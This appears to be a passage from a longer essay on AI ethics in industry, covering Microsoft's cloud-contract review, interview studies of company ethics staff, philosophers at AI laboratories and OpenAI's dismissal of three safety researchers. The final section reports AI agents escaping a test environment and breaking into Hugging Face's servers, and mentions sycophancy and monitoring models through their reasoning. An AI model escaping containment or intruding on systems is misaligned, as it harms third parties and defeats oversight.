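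Microsoft's explanation is that it doesn't read its customers' content. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the *Guardian* and noted that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. The limit is real, and a cloud company that read its customers' files to check on them would create a serious privacy problem.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the second group of reviewers didn't read the ministry's content either. They used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, so at least some of the evidence was in the company's records. They had the advantage of a specific allegation about a particular unit and kind of data, which made the evidence easier to find.

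Microsoft's statements about the affair don't mention the Sensitive Uses programme, so it's unclear whether anyone sent this work there. Someone could easily have overlooked the work because the programme covers AI and much of the dispute was about storage, even though storing a population's phone calls can threaten people's rights more than most chatbots do.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists the changes that the company is making. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported them in early June 2026. They suggest several places where the earlier checks were weak:

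- **Before the contract.** Microsoft is strengthening its review of national security work before it signs.
- **After the contract.** It will review its policies periodically as projects and political circumstances change. A customer can turn ordinary storage into something else without any launch or new form to alert a reviewer.
- **Security clearances.** It is re-examining how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States. Microsoft doesn't say why, but a local employee with a clearance may know things that they can't tell head office.
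- **Reporting.** It is giving staff clearer guidance on when to raise a concern, and has added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its reporting portal, where they can do so anonymously.

The reporting channel may help less than the other changes because employees were already raising the issue. Microsoft had told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in April 2025 that employees could report concerns anonymously, and by May it was publicly acknowledging employees' concerns about Israel. The company also needed someone with the authority and time to investigate as thoroughly as Covington eventually did.

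Outsiders can't check how well the new measures match the failures, because Microsoft has published only a summary of Covington's findings. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complains about the missing findings and is copied to Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer. The digital rights group EFF says it joined Amnesty International and others in a letter of 7 May 2026 that also asked Microsoft to suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

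The decision was correct, but it came late and had a limited effect. Press reports at the time suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud company, where Microsoft's reviewers would have no say.

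## Company ethics staff without the power to decide

Microsoft's reviewers can refuse a project or set conditions on it. Many other people who work on AI ethics inside technology companies can only recommend changes. Some have given researchers anonymous interviews, and their accounts are less flattering than the ones companies publish.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Their employers ranged from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. It's hard to tell which way this skews the results, because unhappy people may be more eager to talk, but those with the worst stories may be forbidden to by their contracts.

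### A warm welcome and little change

Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff. Kate (the names are pseudonyms), a PhD student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said everyone told her they were happy to help. The difficulties began when a recommendation required money and staff time, for example to collect a new dataset, relabel an old one or check a model for fairness. Product managers controlled the money and the staff time, and they also had to meet launch dates that senior leaders had set with investors in mind.

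Teams often called in the ethics staff after training the model, shortly before release. Some interviewees recalled products for which the right solution was not to use AI at all, and a team is unlikely to take that advice a week before launch. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, wondered why product teams came to ethics review so late and thought that earlier contact would remove most of their annoyance.

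One reason is that nobody required them to come earlier. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from the university institute that helped fund the study, mentions a manager who refused when ethics staff asked to delay a launch. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said sometimes no vice president would back a team that got in the way of a colleague's launch.

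Ali and colleagues also spoke to Siva, a director who didn't work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Of the six who replied, five had never heard of such a team at their company, so they couldn't have consulted one. Six replies are too few to show how common this is.

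### Persuasion as the main tool

Without authority, ethics staff had to win people over one at a time. Before presenting his results to a product team, Dave found out who had the most influence on it and made sure that person would attend. Ayesha, another PhD student, had to contact engineers often enough to get things done but not so often that they resented her. Kate learned each team's jargon and rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she thought were loaded words. She told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

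These are sensible ways to earn epistemic trust, which Google's workshop facilitators also worked hard to get. But they make the advice depend on how receptive each team is. Ethics staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so the most careless teams may well have received the least advice.

Persuasion was harder because employers judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that slowing down its platform to reduce harm would cost less money than doing nothing. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company changed nothing. Other product teams accepted fairness tools but wanted to know whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 per cent. Ethics staff often had no answer, because neither the law nor the research provided one.

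Frequent reorganisation then broke up the relationships that staff had built. James had three bosses in three months. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, found the same problem in interviews with 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company, which also employed the researchers. One design manager had found an accessibility expert to help her team, but lost that person's help when the company reorganised and laid people off. A product manager remembered a central accessibility team that people could contact directly or visit in office hours. More recently the company had offered tools and templates, but no one to ask.

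The same design manager said people had been surprised to find that a voice product had no captions. The company's accessibility guidelines already covered captions, but nobody was making sure that people followed them.

In another case, a team wanted to offer AI descriptions of images to blind users, but the company's safety filter blocked descriptions of sexual content. A safety analyst argued that if sighted users could see an image, blind users should be able to get a description of it. The company's safety policy conflicted with its commitment to equal access. Reminders and templates can't settle a conflict like that, so someone has to weigh the two and decide.

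### The personal cost of objecting

Dave started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would in effect have to be the whistle-blower, with no protection. He thought companies put unreasonable pressure on people who had to tell teams to cancel a product but were too junior to cancel it themselves. Sam, who moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, said that arguing loudly for more caution was risky because the official process had no place for it.

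Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often care most about the work. Ayesha, a Black woman, felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and then had to stay diplomatic while colleagues harshly criticised her. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

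Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described exhaustion from repeatedly raising fairness concerns that colleagues dismissed as impractical or unprofitable. Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when their teams expected them to speak for everyone missing from the discussion. This also affects the advice, since someone who expects to lose the argument or their job will probably raise fewer problems.

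### Why ethics staff build reusable processes

*Minimum Viable Ethics* is based on interviews with 26 people at eight US companies, held between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media firms and half for firms that sell mainly to businesses. Five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers wanted to know how ethics staff negotiate with product teams and whether anything changes as a result.

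One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find other people's products to work on. An applied scientist recalled that for a major launch, the ethics staff were given three months and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same scientist said the ethics team had wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and outputs, but the product team saw the ability to handle them as a selling point. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

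Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't delay a launch. One team added a fairness metric to the platform its company used for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. An interviewee said that getting the metric included didn't mean people would act on it. When product teams did act, they often chose a quick fix. One company imposed a list of blocked words before its public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

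Many of these teams therefore tried to replace individual persuasion with permanent tools. They would build a metric or filter for one product, test it there, adapt it for others and finally add it to software that every team already used. One product manager had a five-year plan to extend work on 20 high-priority products to the whole company. At some companies, release reviews also began as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors", in one interviewee's words, and later became compulsory with the support of senior leaders.

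| | Advice made for one team | Reusable process or tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One product at a time, usually one whose team is willing | Every team that uses the shared software or release process |
| Consistency | Differs from project to project | Treats the same problem in the same way |
| Fit | Uses what the adviser learns about this product and its users | Can miss harms peculiar to one product |
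| New technology | Lets staff experiment before anyone knows what good practice is | Works best for problems that staff already understand |
| Cost | Staff pay it again for every product | High at first, then low |

Work tailored to one company can also lead to better tools. Many published fairness methods assume that a company knows its users' race or sex, but often it doesn't. So the ethics team at one social media company devised a metric of how unequally the platform treated individual users overall, hoping that reducing this inequality would also reduce differences between groups.

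The researchers conclude that companies need both kinds of work, which seems right. A tool can check every release for harms the company already knows how to measure, which frees advisers to work on unfamiliar products. But this only works if the company keeps its advisers. At the company Moharana and colleagues studied, tools and templates seem to have replaced the person staff used to ask.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* also recommends a simple way to check whether a tool has any effect. A company that has a fairness metric with a warning threshold can count how often managers approve updates that exceed the threshold. This count would be more informative than the number of teams using the metric.

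### Arguments that product teams accept

According to the 26 interviewees, three arguments tend to work. The most effective concerns the law. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. The second is that an ethical fault is a defect that drives customers away. A product manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how a social media platform pays the people who post on it, which would destroy their trust. The third concerns public crises. Ethics staff get unusual freedom around elections or after a scandal, and an engineer said an emergency measure for sensitive content had grown into a wider project.

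Each argument covers only some ethics work. One interviewee's team had worked on making its systems understandable to users until legal compliance took up most of its time. The engineer who worked on sensitive content also wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team was reluctant because that part of the platform was too small to affect its main targets. One manager said that if there was no legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

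The study's title comes from the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Minimum viable ethics is the part of ethics that a company would accept anyway for legal or commercial reasons.

Kate's approach has the same drawback that Google's facilitators faced when they presented ethics as good for the product. An adviser to the bank can call it a quality problem when the lending software rejects people who would have repaid, because the bank loses their business. But this argument doesn't help if the bank profits most from borrowers who struggle and pay late fees.

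Some interviewees didn't want to make the final decision. They saw their job as giving product managers accurate information, and one thought it right for the manager to decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This is a reasonable division of labour if the manager weighs the information. But the interviewees often admitted they knew little about how product teams made decisions.

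### What has improved since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the 2026 review, covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds real progress:

- **Awareness.** In early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Recent interviewees usually have. In one of the more convincing studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.
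- **Jobs.** Companies now have specialised posts, such as responsible AI engineers and AI ethics specialists, for work that used to depend on volunteers.
- **Routines.** Finding biases no longer depends entirely on chance. Some companies now have set procedures for testing fairness, and some employees' performance targets include documentation.

The lack of support has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the latest, mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams are understaffed because companies assign their engineers to building models, and some staff have time for only superficial bias checks. Start-ups have even fewer people and less time to spare.

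More than 120 studies found that people doing this work also often lacked the knowledge to do it well. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which doesn't work if other columns reveal it. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to call the model fair. An experienced adviser could correct such mistakes quickly, which is one of the better arguments for having advisers as well as tools.

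### How thin the evidence is

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three observed people while they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. The interview studies had 27 participants on average.

The same complaint appears in 120 studies, so it is safe to believe that it is common. The studies don't show that giving ethics staff more time or authority would make products better, because almost nobody has tried it and compared the results. They are also not fully independent of one another. Most recruited people in the United States, only nine included anyone from Asia, and some may have interviewed the same people because the field is small.

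The review's authors aren't outsiders either. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. This is a reason to be cautious about their positive findings, though they also report many negative ones.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that research has concentrated on employees who already champion responsible AI, so it is unclear whether the support that helps them would work for employees who aren't motivated. When an ethics worker says that a product manager ignored good advice, researchers seldom ask the manager, who might say that the advice was vague or came too late to be useful.

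### Conditions that make advice count

These studies point to five conditions that help advice change a product. Since nearly all the evidence comes from interviews, it is useful to separate what people say happened on their projects from what they think would help.

| Condition | Main support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | Staff who met teams at the idea stage could shape the product | Reported experience |
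| Leadership backing | Executives funded new datasets and pushed for fixes that product leaders opposed | Reported experience |
| Time in the schedule | Shared goals and written agreements brought more consistent cooperation | Reported experience |
| A route for escalation | Staff and researchers think disputes need a set path to someone who can decide | Opinion alone |
| Protection for the adviser | Staff describe the risks, and researchers recommend safeguards | Opinion alone |

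**Early involvement** has the same complication as Google's workshops, because the teams that call an adviser early are probably the keenest. Requiring every team to make early contact would remove this difference. A few people interviewed by Ali and colleagues worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of development and had a committee to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked this arrangement. Ali favours such reviews but warns in the Stanford HAI article that a team may tick off the steps it was willing to take anyway and skip the difficult questions.

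**Leadership backing** has the broadest support, and it helped the ethicists in the two American medical AI consortia. It matters most for procedures, because an ethics engineer can add a metric to one team's software if that team agrees, but a compulsory review needs an order from leadership. Such backing is fragile. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that executives could wipe out an ethics team's work overnight, and several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs before or after taking part.

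**Time in the schedule** is hard to find partly because product teams plan two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics staff often need longer. Some interviewees agreed with product teams to spread the fixes over several releases, which keeps the project moving but leaves people who use the first release with the remaining faults. Delay can also end ethics work altogether. At the company Moharana and colleagues studied, a team wanted to do research with employees who use assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities before the research could start.

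**A route for escalation** would let an adviser who disagrees with a product manager take the dispute to somebody senior to both of them. Without one, the adviser can only argue harder or find a sympathetic lawyer. Because someone else would decide, the adviser wouldn't have to become a judge and might keep the candour that Microsoft's reviewers risk losing. The 2026 review recommends clear escalation paths, but the formal review boards that researchers have found are rare and often lack authority. None of the studies compares companies with and without such a route.

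**Protection for the adviser** has equally little evidence behind it. The risks are well documented, but nobody seems to have studied a company that protects its ethics staff properly. Ali and colleagues call for whistle-blower protection, and some of their interviewees suggested bonuses for employees who make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. A bonus would help a little, but it wouldn't make up for the promotion that a successful launch can bring. A company could protect staff more cheaply by having a committee deliver bad news, so that no junior employee has to do it alone.

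### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that companies find it useful to have ethics advisers who can't stop anything. Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that companies publish principles too general for anyone to object to and give nobody the power to enforce them. On this view, companies also focus on engineers' design choices, which draws attention away from bigger questions, such as whether the business should collect so much personal data. Employees who work on ethics learn to suggest only what suits the company. When governments consider regulation, companies can point to this activity as proof that they already regulate themselves.

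Green's main example is Google's dismissal of Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who jointly led its Ethical AI team. They had written a paper with others about the harms and limits of large language models, which were central to Google's business. Google tried to make them retract it, saying it ignored recent technical progress on these problems. Green also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on a European Commission expert group of 52 people, four of them ethicists. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines" that AI should not cross, and he says industry representatives had them removed.

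The later interviews give the critics more support. If a company does nothing about fairness when it is costly and the law doesn't require it, as the product manager in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said, its ethics staff make little difference when the company most needs them.

Ali and colleagues call the ethics washing explanation "overly simplistic". They attribute the gap between promises and practice to "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a formal policy under outside pressure while its daily work still follows other goals. For example, a head teacher may announce a new policy but rarely visit the classrooms where teachers are supposed to apply it. Decoupling can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and determined staff can gradually close the gap.

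This is a fair reply to the accusation of bad faith, but it matters less to people harmed by a product. It also stops being a fair reply once a company's ethics staff have told it for years that they lack time and authority, because the company is then choosing to leave things as they are.

The advisers' work is not ethics washing, because it changed products, if only modestly. Without the advisers, the company would still release its products, but the generative AI product with the disputed feature would probably have had looser limits elsewhere, and the emergency work on sensitive content might never have become a lasting project. The company's wish to look responsible also helps its staff, who can quote its public promises in meetings.

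That reply fails if the advisers' presence helps to delay laws that would achieve more. Green thinks companies use ethics for this purpose, and he has testimony that they try. It is unknown how much regulation this has prevented. Ethics staff are rarely against regulation. The staff Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that it would make leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines, but they worried about crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data on its users.

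Regulation can reward appearances too. According to the 2026 review, legal research on US anti-discrimination law found that companies set up human resources procedures that courts accepted as evidence of compliance, even where little had changed. A law that merely required every AI company to have an ethics adviser could have the same result. A better law would require companies to record what the adviser recommended, what they did about it and why.

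Until such records exist, outsiders can ask a company for an example of ethical advice that led it to delay a launch, drop a feature or lose a customer. Microsoft's refusal to supply face recognition for traffic stops and Google's decision not to release Imagen would both count. A company that has had ethics staff for years and can't name one example has probably been using them for show.

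## Philosophers employed by the leading AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI models now employ publicly named philosophers with reputations to protect. Amanda Askell works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin work at Google DeepMind, according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. Some of them help write the text that their company uses to train its models, a kind of influence that no adviser in the earlier cases had.

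### How many there are

In June 2026, Benjamin Sutherland reported in *The Economist* that AI companies were hiring philosophers. In a July NPR interview, published by Central Florida Public Media as *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), he said the philosophers seemed to be in "pretty senior positions", but that he hadn't been able to get good numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had just hired "a whole bunch", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

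Luciano Floridi, who chaired Digital Catapult's ethics committee, described philosophy departments as "haemorrhaging" staff. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, calls this obvious nonsense because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them. That is a good reply if Floridi meant the whole profession, but a weaker one if he meant the few specialists in AI ethics, since applicants from other areas of philosophy won't replace them. Nobody seems to have counted how many staff have left.

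Other figures are even less informative about the laboratories. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) repeats *The Economist*'s observation that philosophy graduates had lower unemployment than computer science graduates in 2024. Most philosophy graduates never apply to an AI laboratory, so this would probably be true even if the laboratories had hired none.

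The Week also reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company "employed" hundreds of moral philosophers when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but in the 2025 interview where he discussed this, he spoke of consulting them. A philosopher who answers questions about a draft has much less influence than one who writes it and is still there when the company changes it. Liang's *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap* contrasts Google DeepMind and Anthropic with OpenAI, which she describes as treating safety largely as an engineering challenge.

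### Different jobs with the same title

The philosophers do at least three kinds of work, one of which is research. Google DeepMind recruited Shevlin from Cambridge to study consciousness and moral responsibility, according to InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Economist* article. Gabriel led a long report on the ethics of AI assistants in 2024. One of his co-authors, Geoff Keeling, also helped write the rain scenario for Google's workshops.

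Others write the document that states how a model should behave. Askell wrote most of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote significant parts of it. Sutherland puts Google's AI Principles in the same category, but Google's staff use them to judge what the company should build, while Anthropic uses the constitution to shape how the model behaves with users.

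The third job is advising a team on a particular decision, such as whether to release a feature or accept a customer. This is the kind of ethics consultation described in the earlier cases, but there is much less public information about it, because a philosopher's advice against a feature usually stays inside the company, whereas a constitution is easy to publish. Philosophers at these companies may well give such advice every week, but outsiders have no case study like the Loomi one to judge it by.

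### From a passage about honesty to an answer

Anthropic's constitution sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than most people set for themselves. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, including by telling white lies or choosing true statements to give a false impression.

Anthropic trains the model to act on the passage. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations in which a passage is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Training on this material makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, even in conversations the examples don't cover.

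Suppose a user pastes in a wedding speech and writes, "It's perfect, isn't it?" The speech is warm but includes a joke about the groom's former girlfriend. A model that had learned only to please people would probably agree, a tendency AI developers call sycophancy. Under the passage, Claude should praise the parts that work and mention the joke, as gently as it likes, but it can't call the speech perfect.

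Sutherland takes Claude's honesty as a sign of deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do good. Consequentialism, by contrast, judges acts by their results. He points out that a strict rule against lying causes trouble when a lie could save a life. This is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but Anthropic's rule isn't quite absolute. The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Honesty isn't on the list, though Anthropic describes it as close to belonging there.

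The dilemma is also rarer than it looks. If a violent man asks Claude to work out which shelter his wife has gone to, Claude can refuse to help, because the passage restricts deception but not silence. A person hiding someone at home may have to lie because silence would give the secret away, but a chatbot can refuse everyone who asks such a question, so its refusal reveals little.

Sutherland cites the frequent appearance of the word "honesty" in Claude's answers as evidence that ordinary users can see the effect. This is poor evidence of honesty, because a speaker can use the word often without being honest. A better test would be to train two versions of a model, one with the passage and one without, and show both a thousand flawed speeches whose writers are hoping for praise. The laboratory could then count how often each version mentioned the flaw.

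Such a test would be much easier to run than a controlled trial of Google's workshops, because a model can answer the same thousand questions after every change to the document. Philosophers who write for models could therefore learn far more about whether their work succeeds than philosophers who advise people.

### Whether this is ethics consultation

A philosopher who writes a constitution is making a decision about the product instead of informing somebody else's, so the work isn't ethics consultation as described so far. The constitution is closer to a translational tool, but written for a model instead of a developer.

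Writing the document for the model instead of developers removes one of the main weaknesses of checklists. Developers may forget a completed form, but training on the document affects the model's answers even if no one remembers it. The guidance still has to trade flexibility against consistency, though. Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgement, so two conversations that look alike to a user may go differently, while a longer list of fixed rules would give consistently wrong answers in some cases.

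Drafting involves consultation. When a new version of a model is so frank that it upsets grieving users, somebody has to work out whether the passage is wrong, the training examples are unrepresentative, or the model is behaving correctly and the testers dislike it. A philosopher can't settle that without the engineers, and the engineers may not see the difference between the first and third possibilities. The embedded ethicists in Munich do similar work, but a philosopher at a lab can also change the text. I think that combination is new, and that only the part that happens in conversation should be called consultation.

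A behaviour document also leaves out most of the decisions that the earlier cases were about. It can govern how Claude speaks to a worker, but it doesn't determine what the company charges, whose data the company trains on, when it launches or whether it should build the next model. A philosopher whose job is the document could therefore have a great deal of influence over how Claude behaves and almost none over those decisions.

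Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The philosopher Oisín Keohane mentions this in an interview quoted in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026). The refusal is an example of a company giving something up for ethical reasons. But a company's leaders make decisions of this size, and without some record of who advised them, the refusal can't be credited to the philosophers.

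### Philosophers as a shop window

Critics accuse the laboratories of a form of ethics washing. According to InternetUA, they argue that companies can use philosophers to show regulators how responsible they are without changing how they develop AI. The Week adds that hiring philosophers also serves as advertising, because it makes the models look advanced enough to need the attention of serious people. It reports the fear that philosophical research is becoming an extension of the laboratories' marketing, since even philosophers who can work freely are employed by companies that answer to investors.

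The reply is strongest for the people who write behaviour documents. A company can ignore a statement of principles, but training a model on a document changes the product. Publishing the document also helps, because a user who catches Claude telling a flattering lie can point to the passage it contradicts. Ethics staff in the interview studies would have welcomed such a specific commitment.

Still, a company can write such a document without giving up much revenue. Honesty is a selling point for an assistant, much as trust was for Loomi, so the wedding speech doesn't show much about what happens when ethics and revenue conflict. A harder case is a firm that builds a companion app on Claude and would like its lonely customers to think they are talking to a person. Under the constitution, Claude may take on a character with another name, but it shouldn't deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely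 asks. That rule could lose Anthropic a customer, so rules like it are better evidence against the critics than senior job titles are.

The objection about pay has more force against research. If Shevlin concluded that a model might be able to suffer, Google DeepMind would have an expensive problem, and if he concluded the opposite, critics would point to his salary. His employer can't remove that suspicion by being generous, but it could help by guaranteeing in advance that he may publish either conclusion. Moerenhout and colleagues want this guarantee in the contracts of ethicists whom companies pay.

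Keohane told *The Irish Times* that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is "overselling it", but that whether it can make AI ethical is no longer a merely academic question. That seems right, and it suggests judging the laboratories by their individual documents and decisions. The number of philosophers they employ is unknown, and knowing it would not help much.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

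An adviser who doubts a company's answer may want to ask somebody outside it. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky such contact can be, though the people involved were not ethics consultants. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on technical safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

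In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR reported in late August. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a month later.

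OpenAI said an investigation found that the dismissed researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR.

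The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety above its near-term interests. All three deny leaking to the press.

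The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about the rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say that nobody had handled an investigation like this before and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a clear rule about confidential files and no rule about what to tell an outside investigator who needs to see them. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts without seeing the policies, the messages and the findings. OpenAI's silence on the details isn't evidence against it, because employers often have legal reasons not to discuss dismissals.

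The case shows that talking to outsiders can be an employee's assigned task and still end up in a dispute about their dismissal. It doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety concern, and it isn't direct evidence of how a laboratory would treat a philosopher. But an ethics adviser could easily end up in a similar dispute. Someone who wants to know how a companion app affects lonely people has to describe it to some of them, or to a psychologist, perhaps months before the launch. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations. An ethicist should ask for the same thing in writing before taking the job, including who can approve a disclosure and how quickly they must answer.

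The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.
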